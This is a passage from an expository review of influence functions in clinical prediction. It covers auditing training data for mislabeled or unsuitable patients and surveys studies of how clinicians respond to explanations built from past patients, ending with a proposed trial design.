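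Finally, the list cannot show whether 49% is the right risk for this man. The five patients account for almost none of the prediction, so checking how well they match him and whether their records are correct would neither confirm nor refute it. If D's outcome were wrong, for example, correcting it would change the predicted risk only to 49.01%. To find out whether the model's risks are accurate, the hospital has to take patients the developers did not use to fit the model and count how many of those with a predicted risk near 49% died.

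## Finding faulty or unsuitable patients in the training data

If D's lactate of 15.0 is a typing error, correcting it would barely change one man's predicted risk. But a thousand such errors could distort the model for everyone, and doctors would not find them by checking lists at the bedside. A data team can use influence functions to rank all the training patients at once, so clinicians can review the records most likely to matter. Some of those records will contain errors, and others will be correct but belong to people unsuitable for the model's purpose, such as someone with undiagnosed diabetes in a group meant to be healthy.

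### The audit procedure

The team first decides which quantity to attribute to the training patients. In the formula for the removal effect, the team can replace ∇f, the gradient of the index patient's output, with the gradient of any other quantity that depends smoothly on the model.

| Suspected problem | Quantity to attribute | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcomes or measurements | Each training patient's own loss | Only the training data |
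| Too many errors in one subgroup, such as patients over 80 | Average loss for that subgroup | Held-out patients whose outcomes clinicians have checked |
| Training patients unsuitable for the model's purpose | A clinical measure, such as the separation between sick and healthy people | Held-out sick and healthy people |

Self-influence is a patient's influence on the model's loss for that same patient. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that a wrongly recorded patient tends to have high self-influence because the model has to adjust to fit that one record, whereas other patients' records help it fit a correct one.

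The rest of the audit has six steps:

1. Divide the held-out patients into two halves at random. Use one half to calculate the scores and keep the other for judging the result. (Self-influence needs only the second half.)
2. Rank the training patients, and decide in advance how many records the clinicians can review.
3. Mix in some randomly chosen training patients without telling the reviewers which they are. The error rate among them shows whether the ranking does better than chance.
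4. Ask the clinicians to compare each record with the original chart and to judge whether it is wrong, correct but unsuitable, or correct and suitable.
5. Correct the wrong records. For unsuitable patients, write an exclusion rule on medical grounds and apply it to the whole dataset, including patients with low scores.
6. Refit the model. If the team removed anyone, fit another version without the same number of randomly chosen patients, and compare the two on the second half of the held-out patients.

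### Undiagnosed illness in UK Biobank

The most complete medical example, *Attributing Cohen's d* (Snel and Schulz, 2026), follows most of these steps but doesn't include a chart review. It uses UK Biobank, a database of about 500,000 British adults, to study models that predict a person's age from a brain scan or a blood sample. Developers fit such a model to healthy people, then treat a predicted age well above the real one as a sign of disease. A 50-year-old with a predicted age of 55 has an age gap of five years. If the "healthy" group includes people with undiagnosed diabetes, the model may learn to treat their blood results as normal variation and become worse at detecting the disease.

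The models were ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large parameters. One used 1,440 measurements from brain scans and the other 251 substances in the blood. Each was fitted to 40,000 people with no diagnosis of the disease under study, either before or after their scan or blood test. The researchers then compared the age gaps of people who had the disease (cases) with those of people of the same age and sex who did not (controls), using Cohen's d:

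d = (mean gap in cases − mean gap in controls) / pooled standard deviation of the gaps

Each training person's score estimates how much d would rise if that person were left out of the training data. It is calculated with the gradient of d in place of ∇f. The scores were computed on half of the matched pairs, and the results come from the other half.

Exact leave-one-out retraining is fast for ridge regression, so Snel and Schulz could check every influence score against it. The 10% of people with the highest influence scores overlapped by 98.9% to 99.8% with the top 10% from exact retraining. Switching between the two rankings changed d by at most 0.009.

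They then removed the top-ranked people, refitted the model and repeated the process with ten random seeds. The table gives the average d.

| Disease and model | Nobody removed | 10% removed at random | 10% removed by influence | 50% removed by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, blood | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 1.66 |
| Chronic kidney disease, blood | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Multiple sclerosis, brain | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
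| Stroke and related diseases, brain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Removing patients by influence worked better than removing them at random in every seed. Because the random removals left d almost unchanged, the gain must come from which patients were removed, not how many. Snel and Schulz recommend using the same seed for both kinds of removal and reporting the difference within each seed. With only 84 multiple sclerosis cases, d varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15, but the difference at 10% removal varied by only 0.03.

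Which measure worked better also depended on the number of cases. For multiple sclerosis, attributing the difference in mean age gap worked better than attributing d, by 0.04 to 0.08. With 1,000 cases, d was slightly better. The standard deviation in d is hard to estimate from a few dozen people, so the difference in means is the better choice for a hospital with few cases.

It is less clear why removal worked. In the diabetes model, the mean age gap rose from 8.7 to 25.4 years for the cases and stayed within half a year of zero for the controls. A 25-year gap is hard to take literally as ageing. The refitted model separates people with diabetes from others much better, but that doesn't prove that the people removed were ill.

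The evidence that the people flagged for diabetes had undiagnosed diabetes is modest. Compared with other people of the same age and sex in the training data, they had higher HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. They also had a higher body mass index and rated their own health as worse. The model had no access to HbA1c, so the difference in HbA1c supports this explanation. But that difference was only 0.16 standard deviations. If HbA1c followed a normal distribution, the flagged person would have the higher value in about 55% of random pairs of one flagged person and one comparison person, compared with 50% by chance. The flagged group is therefore unlikely to consist mainly of people with undiagnosed diabetes. Snel and Schulz describe undiagnosed illness as a working hypothesis and leave writing readable exclusion criteria to future work.

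Chronic kidney disease did not fit the hypothesis. Removing the flagged people more than doubled d, but they looked no less healthy than the others on these markers. They differed most from the others in ethnicity, by 0.077 standard deviations. Snel and Schulz cannot tell whether this reflects a difference in disease risk or a fairness problem. If the removals exclude healthy people from one ethnic group, the model learns a narrower range of normal ageing, and other healthy members of that group may later appear ill. A higher d could hide this when most cases and controls come from the majority ethnic group. Before accepting the removals, a team should compare the age gaps of healthy people within each ethnic group under the old and new models.

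### Planted errors in digits and chest X-rays

Researchers often test error detection by planting wrong labels, so that they know which ones are wrong. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) took handwritten 4s and 9s from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, giving about 1,190 wrong labels among 11,791 training images. For each training image, they averaged its influence on the loss of all the test images the model misclassified. At one threshold, this average flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.40% of the others. A reviewer checking the flagged images would find about 1,070 wrong labels and 42 correct ones.

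Their second test used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They changed the labels of 20% of the X-rays marked as showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. The X-rays with flipped labels again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled X-rays than in the first test. For the one misclassified X-ray they examined in detail, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels, compared with all ten in the corresponding MNIST example.

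Jørgensen and colleagues regard three flipped images out of ten as better than chance because 20% of the training labels were wrong. But they flipped 20% of the positive labels, which is about 10% of all labels if half of the X-rays were positive. Ten random images would then include at least three flipped ones about 7% of the time, so this example is weak evidence. The calculation may be part of the problem because it used the Hessian of only the last layer in a network with 11 million parameters. They also suspect that the network had not fully learned the structure of the X-rays.

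Tests with planted errors show that the software can find isolated labels that contradict the rest of the data. Real errors can be harder to find because they often occur in ambiguous cases, so some researchers plant errors that are easy to make. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, changed 10% of labels to the wrong label that a trained model gave the highest probability. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, compared random errors with errors between diagnoses that a classifier tended to confuse. They measured their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. With 20% of labels wrong, the score on skin images was 66% for random errors and 59% for errors between easily confused diagnoses, while on prostate tissue the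 two scores were nearly the same (77% and 78%).

Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Suppose 60 of 100 training patients on a palliative ward died, but a software fault left only 10 of the deaths in the database. If the model has an input for this ward, the fitted model will give these patients a risk of about 10%. The 50 patients wrongly recorded as survivors will each have a loss of 0.11, and the 10 recorded deaths will each have a loss of 2.3. A search for high losses or high self-influence would therefore flag the recorded deaths, which are correct, and miss the wrong records. The same fault would affect the records of held-out patients from the ward, so clinicians need to check those patients' outcomes before the team attributes a subgroup's errors to training patients.

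### Tracing errors in psoriasis photographs

In *GRASP-PsONet* (2025), Pal, Kamran and colleagues applied a related method, TracIn, to real medical data. Their model estimates the severity of psoriasis from 46 phone photographs per patient visit. It misclassified 9 of 64 validation visits. For each of these 9, they used TracIn to find the training photographs that contributed most to the error, then removed those photographs and retrained the model.

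Removing 8.2% of the 28,060 training photographs raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90, but removing 13.3% lowered it to 0.83. With a different type of network, removing 13.3% raised the AUROC the most, from 0.72 to 0.89. A cut-off that improves one model can therefore make another worse. Pal and colleagues report no comparison with removing photographs at random. They also chose the cut-off using the same 64 visits that had supplied the errors, although they measured the final AUROC on separate patients.

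One study used self-influence to look for inconsistent ratings. Among 100 visits that two dermatologists had rated, about 16 had different ratings. Reviewing the 30% of visits with the highest self-influence scores found more than 90% of these disagreements, so the dermatologists disagreed on roughly half of the reviewed visits. A disagreement doesn't show which dermatologist was right, but a team can ask for a third opinion on those visits.

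### Comparison with simpler detectors

The simplest detector ranks patients by loss. In a logistic regression, self-influence is approximately

(y − p)² xᵀH⁻¹x

where H is summed over the patients. The first factor rises with the loss, and the second measures how unusual the patient's measurements are. Patient D, who survived a lactate of 15.0, has a loss of 3.4. A 60-year-old who was breathing unaided, had a lactate of 1.5 and died has a loss of 3.1. With the averages assumed in the previous section, D's self-influence is nevertheless about 11 times as high.

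That difference is useful for finding mistyped measurements, since typing errors often produce extreme values, but it is a disadvantage when searching for wrong outcomes. If outcome errors are equally likely for all patients and the model's risks are right, a higher loss always means a higher chance of an error, and the second factor only makes the ranking less accurate. *DataInf* (2023) adds that correctly labelled examples can also have a large influence if they are ambiguous and close to the boundary between two classes.

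Published comparisons do not show a clear advantage for influence functions. In *f-INE* (2025), with 20% of MNIST labels wrong, TracIn found about 4% more of the errors than influence functions did, and TRAK found about 10% fewer. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), influence functions tied for second place behind KNN-Shapley, which values each example by how well its label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours. A hospital can use the same idea by checking whether a patient's outcome differs from those of similar patients.

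Other detectors track the model during training. The area under the margin, for example, sums how much higher the model scores the recorded label than the alternatives at each stage. Li and colleagues tested this on real errors in CheXpert, where software extracted the labels from written reports and five radiologists supplied the correct ones. The area under the margin had an F1 score of 80%, and their own detector, which tracks the model's uncertainty and whether its prediction matches the label, had 84%. They did not test influence functions, and their results cannot be compared directly with those of Jørgensen and colleagues, who planted their errors and reported no F1 score.

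In *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) valued 2,000 chest X-rays by their effect on the accuracy of a logistic regression that detected pneumonia. They used Data Shapley, which averages an example's effect over many subsets of the training data. Three radiologists found wrong labels on 65 of the 100 lowest-valued images, compared with 20 of 100 random ones. But removing images with low leave-one-out values did no better than removing images at random. Influence functions estimate leave-one-out values, so they may do no better either.

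The choice of measure may explain much of this failure. Accuracy on 500 validation images can change only in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so removing one training image usually leaves it unchanged. The average loss would reflect much smaller effects. Even a high Data Shapley value did not guarantee a correct label, since 22 of the 100 highest-valued images were mislabeled.

A loss-based search can work on hospital records without any of these methods. In *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement*, researchers selected 64 patients whose recorded diabetes status contradicted a model's confident prediction. Panels of at least three physicians, who did not know which status came from the record and which from the model, agreed with the model in 52 cases, including 37 of the 39 in which the physicians had high confidence.

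A team looking for wrongly recorded outcomes should therefore start with the loss, which every model already provides. Influence functions are worth the extra work when the team wants to know which patients cause errors in a subgroup or worsen a clinical measure, because a patient's own loss does not show this.

### Which decision-makers shaped a model

Some models learn from clinicians' decisions, such as which emergency patients to treat first. For these models, the team can add up influence by clinician instead of by patient. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) calculates how a prediction would change if all of one expert's cases received slightly more weight, then divides by the number of cases.

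They use these scores to find out whether a confident prediction reflects a consensus among the experts or the habits of one of them. They rank the experts by the size of their influence and calculate the average rank, weighted by influence. If four experts have influences of 8, 1, 1 and 0, the average rank is 1.3, which means one expert dominates. Four equal influences would give 2.5. They also check what share of the total influence pushes towards the prediction.

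In a simulation with emergency department data and 20 invented triage experts, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a combined model on the experts' decisions where the experts seemed to agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. In one scenario, a single expert assessed 95% of the women and denied priority to all of them. A model trained only on decisions had an AUROC of 0.62, while the combined model reached 0.80, about the same as a model trained only on outcomes. The method can therefore detect one expert's bias, but when all 20 experts denied priority to every woman, the combined model's AUROC fell to 0.60 because the method treated their shared bias as expertise.

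A hospital could use the same calculation to find out how much a mortality model depends on patients whose treatment one consultant decided to withdraw. It should look at these patients' total influence as well as their average influence, because thousands of patients can together shape a model even if each has little effect. The total may be high because the consultant treats the sickest patients, so it is not evidence of poor judgement.

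### Rare patients with correct records

The greatest danger in an audit is deleting patients whose records are correct. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) warn that detectors often flag rare cases and members of small classes because models find them hard to predict. These may be the most useful examples in the data. They define a label as wrong if its true probability falls below a chosen threshold, but acknowledge that this definition doesn't suit every purpose. It clearly doesn't suit mortality prediction, where some patients with a 4% risk of death can be expected to die.

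Suppose that 10,000 training patients have a true risk of 4%, and that the database has the wrong outcome for 1% of them. Of the 400 patients who died, 4 appear as survivors. Of the 9,600 who survived, 96 appear as deaths. The database therefore shows 492 deaths, about a fifth of them wrong. All 492 patients have a high loss, and the team could treat them in three ways:

| Action | Death rate in the training data |
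|---|---|
| Leave the records alone | 4.9% |
| Delete all 492 recorded deaths | 0% |
| Check the 492 charts and correct the 96 errors | 4.0% |

Deleting the suspicious patients does far more harm than leaving the errors in. The team might not notice, because the refitted model would look excellent on held-out data cleaned by the same rule.

Ranking deaths and survivors separately helps, since deaths would otherwise fill most of the list in a dataset where 9% of patients died. George and colleagues describe similar methods that select trusted examples within each class. The team can also count how many patients of each age group, diagnosis and ethnicity would remain after the removals. Whichever ranking the team uses, it still needs to check the patients' charts. If D's chart confirms both the lactate of 15.0 and the survival, D should stay in the data, because few other training patients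 were so ill and survived.

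## How clinicians respond to explanations made of past patients

A correct explanation can still be useless to a doctor, so Tonekaboni and colleagues asked clinicians what they would want from one. They interviewed ten at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The clinicians were lukewarm about explanations that used past patients, although Epifano and colleagues cite these interviews in support of their mortality app.

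### What intensive care clinicians asked for

In the interviews, the intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm warning that a patient they had not been worried about might have a cardiac arrest within minutes. The emergency clinicians imagined a system that gave a high risk score to a patient who looked well. The interviewers then went through several kinds of explanation and asked, among other things, whether examples of similar patients would help.

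The clinicians thought that past patients could help with some tasks, such as finding a diagnosis, but they did not like the idea for settings where they have little time. Some were curious about how doctors had treated similar patients and how those patients had fared. They also warned that patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways, so it matters how the software defines similarity. They repeatedly asked for the measurements behind an individual patient's prediction, which they could compare with their own judgement.

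These answers are limited evidence about a mortality model. The ten clinicians already knew about machine learning, and Tonekaboni and colleagues do not report how many of them disliked the idea of explanations made of past patients. Reading anything is also unattractive when an alarm leaves only minutes to act, whereas the doctor treating the man with a lactate of 6.0 may have hours. The interviewers asked about *similar* patients, so nobody gave an opinion on a list that starts with someone like patient D, who survived a lactate of 15.0.

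### Two meanings of "instance-level"

Epifano and colleagues write that they provide instance-level explanations to satisfy constraints "requested by clinicians", and they cite the Toronto interviews. The citation looks wrong at first, because Tonekaboni and colleagues use the term "instance-level explanations" for explanations made of past patients, and these did not appeal to the clinicians.

But the app shows scores for one patient's measurements, which is close to what the clinicians did ask for. If "instance-level" means "about a single prediction", the citation is fair. Other researchers use the term this way too, including Hou and Wang (2025), who apply it to highlighted words and written reasons as well as to past patients in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*.

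The choice of method probably added to the confusion, because Tonekaboni and colleagues list influence functions as a typical way to explain a prediction with examples from the data. They also note that nobody had evaluated the method on complex clinical models. The interviews support showing a doctor the measurements that matter for her patient, but not a list of past patients in an emergency.

### Ten oncologists and two or three "influential" patients

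*Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of such a list. Ten oncologists at a Madrid hospital said what they were thinking while they looked at a model's predictions. The model estimated the risk that early-stage lung cancer would return, and its developers had records from 1,348 patients. The oncologists first saw only a risk score of 61% for a straightforward patient, then the same score with an explanation made up of a few "influential" patients from the training data. Finally, they saw a more complex patient with the score and explanation together.

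A purpose-built rule called ExamplE, not an influence function, chose these patients. The model represents patients and their characteristics as a network of linked facts, and ExamplE samples and filters examples from that network. Anjara and colleagues describe the chosen patients both as influential and as having similar clinical features. Their results therefore concern how clinicians experience seeing past patients as an explanation, not whether removal effects are accurate or useful.

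Seven of the ten oncologists said the past patients confused them, and only three understood the idea. Several saw only two or three past patients on the screen and so thought the model had compared their patient with just those, although the screen also showed that the score was based on more than 1,000 patients. One objected that it is very difficult to predict relapse from such a small sample. For the complex patient, the same oncologist rejected the comparison because the past patient had received a different type of surgery and treatment.

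| Question | Oncologists out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Found the past patients confusing or misleading | 7 |
| Felt overwhelmed by the system | 5 |
| Found the system useful in its current form | 4 |
| Could not see it fitting into their working day | 6 |
| Would recommend it to a colleague | 3 |

Four of the six clinicians who saw no place for the system said they would use it if the developers changed it. Many wanted to know which of the patient's characteristics raised the risk, or how the risk would change with a different treatment. Some thought the system would suit research better than daily work. The score alone did not satisfy them either, and the past patients at least made it clear to some that the score was based on data.

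One oncologist objected to a past patient whose treatment differed. A list from an influence function would probably provoke more objections like this, because influence functions favour patients whose outcomes the model predicted poorly. Some of the oncologists' confusion may have come from the way the researchers introduced the system. A one-minute video explained its purpose but deliberately left out how it worked. Most of the oncologists were also speaking a second language. All ten worked in the same department and could have influenced one another, and none saw a feature attribution for comparison.

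### Retrieved patients in mortality prediction

Hou and Wang did compare several explanations, and for death in hospital. Their model reads the admission notes of intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. They recruited 32 American clinicians through a freelancing website, 25 of them nurses and three of them doctors, and showed each person one example of four kinds of explanation:

- LIME, shown as coloured highlights on words that count towards death or survival.
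- Attention, shown as highlights on the words to which the neural network gave most weight internally.
- The three training patients with the most similar notes, with matching and differing medical terms in different colours.
- Reasons for and against the prediction, written by the language model GPT-4.

Fifteen clinicians ranked the written reasons first, 12 ranked LIME first, and none ranked attention first. Retrieved patients came last for use in real clinical settings, with a reported average rank of 4. An average of exactly 4 out of 4 would require every clinician to rank them last, but the other three methods account for only 27 of the 32 first choices, so the reported figure may be a median. On understandability, clinicians' rankings of the retrieved patients were spread almost evenly from first to last.

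The order was different for trust. Many more clinicians said that retrieved patients or written reasons increased their trust than said the same about either kind of highlighting. Seven clinicians mentioned clinical uses for retrieved patients, such as planning treatment or supporting a diagnosis, while 14 criticised the quality of the matches. Hou and Wang suggest that past cases build trust because clinicians rely on their own experience with earlier patients.

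This extra trust may not be deserved. The software retrieved only patients whose outcome matched the prediction. If the model predicted death, all three retrieved patients had died, even if most similar patients in the database had survived. The display would look just as convincing when the prediction was wrong. In addition, a separately trained model chose the patients, so the prediction may not have depended on them. Hou and Wang removed examples with obvious errors before the survey, so the clinicians had little chance to show whether they would notice one.

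### Developers have more use for training examples

Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who build or use machine learning systems, five of them in healthcare, for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, one of two linked studies on training data attribution. None had heard of the method. The developers, who spend much of their time finding missing values, wrong labels and outdated records, could see how it would help. One interviewee doubted that a single training example would be informative in a large dataset and preferred to look at whole collections of examples.

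A doctor who worked with diagnostic software wanted to see cases similar to the current one, to judge how far to trust the prediction. But the doctor called an interest in the training data "a luxury" that takes time, and thought it "absolutely unrealistic" to go back and forth with the software. This is one doctor's opinion, though it agrees with the Toronto interviews.

The follow-up, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024), concentrated on developers. In an online survey, 31 of them investigated one wrong prediction by a bird classifier and one by a credit scoring model. They could choose whether to see the effect of removing a training example, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight. They had no clear preference among these, although most research concentrates on removal. They clearly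 preferred seeing ten examples to seeing fewer, and because ten was the maximum, some might have wanted more. The scenarios were not medical, but a preference for more examples would also make sense for a mortality model, in which removing a single patient changes the index patient's risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### From stated trust to better decisions

Trust is calibrated when a clinician relies on a model as much as its accuracy warrants, following its advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A clinician who follows wrong advice is over-relying on the model, and one who rejects correct advice is under-relying on it. An explanation that raises trust can therefore do harm by leading clinicians to follow wrong advice.

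Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor follows 70% of the advice, regardless of whether it is right, and decides the opposite in the remaining cases. She makes 62 correct decisions. If an explanation persuades her to follow 90% of the advice, just as indiscriminately, she makes 74 correct decisions but catches only 2 of the model's 20 errors instead of 6. An experiment that gave only correct advice would show her accuracy rising from 70% to 90% and would not reveal this over-reliance.

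Most research has measured trust by asking clinicians about it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies, selected from 778 screened articles, that tested how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, could increase or reduce it in two, and had no clear effect in three. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and none tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate.

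Two of the ten studies, both by Naiseh and colleagues, included examples of similar cases among several kinds of explanation. In one, clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, or used explanations to confirm what they already thought. In the other, 41 practitioners considered recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions. They found examples and counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have changed the recommendation) easier to understand than the other kinds. They were also more willing to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report these last two results for explanations in general, so examples may have done better or worse than the rest.

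### Similar cases in a strep throat experiment

The best measurements of how clinicians decide when shown past patients come from Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. They asked 121 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose strep throat from symptoms and a smartphone photograph. Everyone first judged four patients using the Centor score, an established rule that adds up points for age and symptoms. They then judged four more patients with advice from an AI system and one of three explanations, assigned at random. The explanations were the system's overall accuracy figures, how much four visible signs such as pus contributed to the prediction, or photographs of four other patients. Two of the patients in the photographs looked similar and had the predicted diagnosis,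 and two had the opposite diagnosis.

| Measure | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature contributions | AI with other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 121 | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Sensitivity (share of strep cases recognised) | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Specificity (share of other cases recognised) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
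| Patients without strep sent for a test | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Stated trust, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Stated understanding, out of 7 | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

Showing other patients gave the highest specificity, significantly above both the Centor score and feature contributions. This is the most favourable result for past patients in any of these studies. Its serious weakness is that the system was a mock-up whose advice was always correct, so clinicians were right whenever they agreed with it. Each person judged two patients with strep throat and two without, so the agreement rate is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The examples may have helped clinicians to see what was in the photographs, or they may only have made the advice more persuasive, which would have lowered accuracy if the advice had been wrong.

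The result for specificity also depends on only two patients, and the researchers chose the similar photographs by hand. No group received the AI's advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. The Centor score was a weak comparison because it gave even the patients with strep throat a likelihood of only 11–17%, while the AI system classified them as positive.

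Participants followed the AI system more often than the Centor score, yet none of the three groups rated it as more trustworthy. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of their behaviour.

### When the advice is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues tested how wrong AI advice affects clinicians in a randomized study of 457 American hospital clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map marked the parts of the X-ray that had affected the prediction. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points,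 or by 9.1 points with heat maps. This 2.2-point difference was small enough to be due to chance.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes another study in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate than those without, but overruled the model's wrong outputs less often. The doctor in the numerical example likewise became more accurate but caught fewer errors.

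Both results are about feature attribution in images. Seeing a past patient's case could make an error easier to notice, for instance if a doctor sees that patient E's high lactate came from a seizure. But a real person's survival could also be more persuasive than a coloured patch on an X-ray, and so make over-reliance worse. The chemotherapy study is the only one here that combined examples of past cases with wrong recommendations, and there was no sign in its results that explanations protected anyone.

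### What clinicians said in 2026

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians discussed a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate, and saw two feature attributions for the same alert. For one patient, the main factor in the first explanation was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second explanation did not include it.

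The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much as long as the prediction was right, which it was in both scenarios. They would examine the patient after an alert anyway. Six said that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations, and eleven said that trust grows with using a tool repeatedly and seeing the results. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and that they matter more to junior staff than to senior staff. The clinicians' tolerance is sensible at the bedside, but it means that a hospital cannot count on them to notice a faulty explanation, so the tool's developers have to test the explanations before anyone sees them.

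Twelve of the 14 also said they trust a tool more when it fits their own reasoning. An influential exception such as patient D might therefore lower a doctor's trust in a sound prediction.

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, another specialist and two nurses in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first among three explanations, with counterfactuals second overall and short if-then rules last. Haas and colleagues class counterfactuals as "example-based", but these were invented variations on the index patient's own blood results, and no participant was shown a past patient's case. The ranking is therefore evidence that clinicians like SHAP, but it doesn't show whether they prefer it to explanations made of past patients.

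Several participants could not read the SHAP chart at first, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation solved the problem. The Madrid oncologists received no such help with their influential patients, so their confusion may have come as much from the lack of instruction as from the use of past patients as explanations.

### The case for showing past patients

The table sorts the evidence by whether clinicians saw past patients at all, and whether the researchers tested their decisions with wrong advice.

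| Study | Clinicians | Past patients shown? | How chosen | Response to wrong advice tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | 10 | Discussed only | Similarity | No |
| Anjara and colleagues | 10 | Yes | Graph heuristic | No |
| Hou and Wang | 32 | Yes | Similar notes, same outcome as predicted | No |
| Gomez and colleagues | 121 | Yes | By hand, partly for similarity | No |
| Naiseh and colleagues, in Rosenbacke and colleagues | 41 | Yes, as one of four kinds | Similarity | Yes |
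| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 | No, heat maps | – | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 | No, feature attribution | – | No |
| Haas and colleagues | 15 | No, SHAP, counterfactuals and rules | – | No |

No study in the table used an influence function to choose which past patients to show clinicians. Much of the reluctance that clinicians expressed concerns urgent decisions, but a doctor preparing for a weekly review of difficult cases, or teaching junior staff, has time to read five records. The Australian clinicians thought that explanations were most useful to junior staff and in complex cases, and experienced colleagues tend to bring up earlier patients in those same situations.

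Explanations made of past patients also include information that a SHAP chart leaves out. A clinician who reads about E's seizure, for example, may know something about such patients that the developers do not. Nobody has yet measured how often clinicians use this knowledge.

However, most of clinicians' enthusiasm is for explanations that show similar patients. The clinicians in Toronto wanted to know how others had treated people like their own patient, and the doctor Nguyen and colleagues interviewed wanted to judge the prediction against similar cases. Influence functions instead identify the records that shaped the model, and whether this helps clinicians at the bedside needs to be tested separately.

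### A trial of influence functions

A decisive trial would use a logistic regression whose influence estimates had already matched the results of refitting, so that a poor result could not be due to inaccurate estimates. Intensive care doctors and nurses would each assess 12 cases, drawn at random from about 100 real patients not used to fit the model. For each case, they would estimate the risk of death, see the model's prediction with one kind of explanation, and then estimate the risk again. The mortality app's users gave an estimate only before they saw the prediction.

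Chance would decide which of four displays each clinician saw:

- The predicted risk alone.
- The predicted risk with a SHAP chart.
- The predicted risk with the five most similar training patients, whatever their outcomes.
- The predicted risk with five influential training patients, their removal effects, and the effect of removing a larger group of patients like them.

Both lists of patients would have the same layout and a note that the prediction depends on all 200,000 training patients, because some of the Madrid oncologists thought it came from two or three. Everyone would receive the same amount of instruction and practice.

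Four of the 12 predictions would be wrong for a known reason. For two of them, the developers would fit the model to data in which many deaths at a few hospitals had been relabeled as survivals. The influential patients should then include a suspicious number of survivors from those hospitals. For the other two, the index patient's lactate would be mistyped, which should stand out in the SHAP chart. This would test each type of explanation on both errors it should reveal and errors it might hide. The developers would choose errors large enough to move the predicted risk by at least 15 percentage points.

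The main measurement would be how far clinicians move towards the model:

weight given to the model = (second estimate − first estimate) / (model's risk − first estimate)

A clinician who starts at 30%, sees a prediction of 49% and settles on 40% has moved 10 of the 19 percentage points toward the model, which gives it a weight of 0.53. This ratio becomes unstable when the first estimate is already close to the model's, so the researchers would exclude such cases by a rule fixed in advance. Each clinician's score would be the average weight given to sound predictions minus the average weight given to faulty ones. An explanation that raised both weights equally would make the model more persuasive without helping clinicians tell sound predictions from faulty ones.

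The two most important comparisons are influential patients against the risk alone and influential patients against similar patients. If clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting an improvement of 0.15 in either comparison with 80% power would take about 136 clinicians per display, or 544 in all. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457, so recruiting 544 is ambitious but possible.

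The researchers should also record how long each assessment takes and compare the second estimates with the patients' outcomes. At the end, they could ask the clinicians who saw influential patients whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if a particular survivor were removed from the training data. Clinicians who cannot answer have not understood the list, even if they say they liked it.

If showing clinicians influential patients improved calibration more than showing them similar patients, a hospital would have a reason to pay for the extra calculation and arrange access to the training records. If both worked equally well, similar patients would be the better choice, because a hospital can find them in its own records without the model's parameters.
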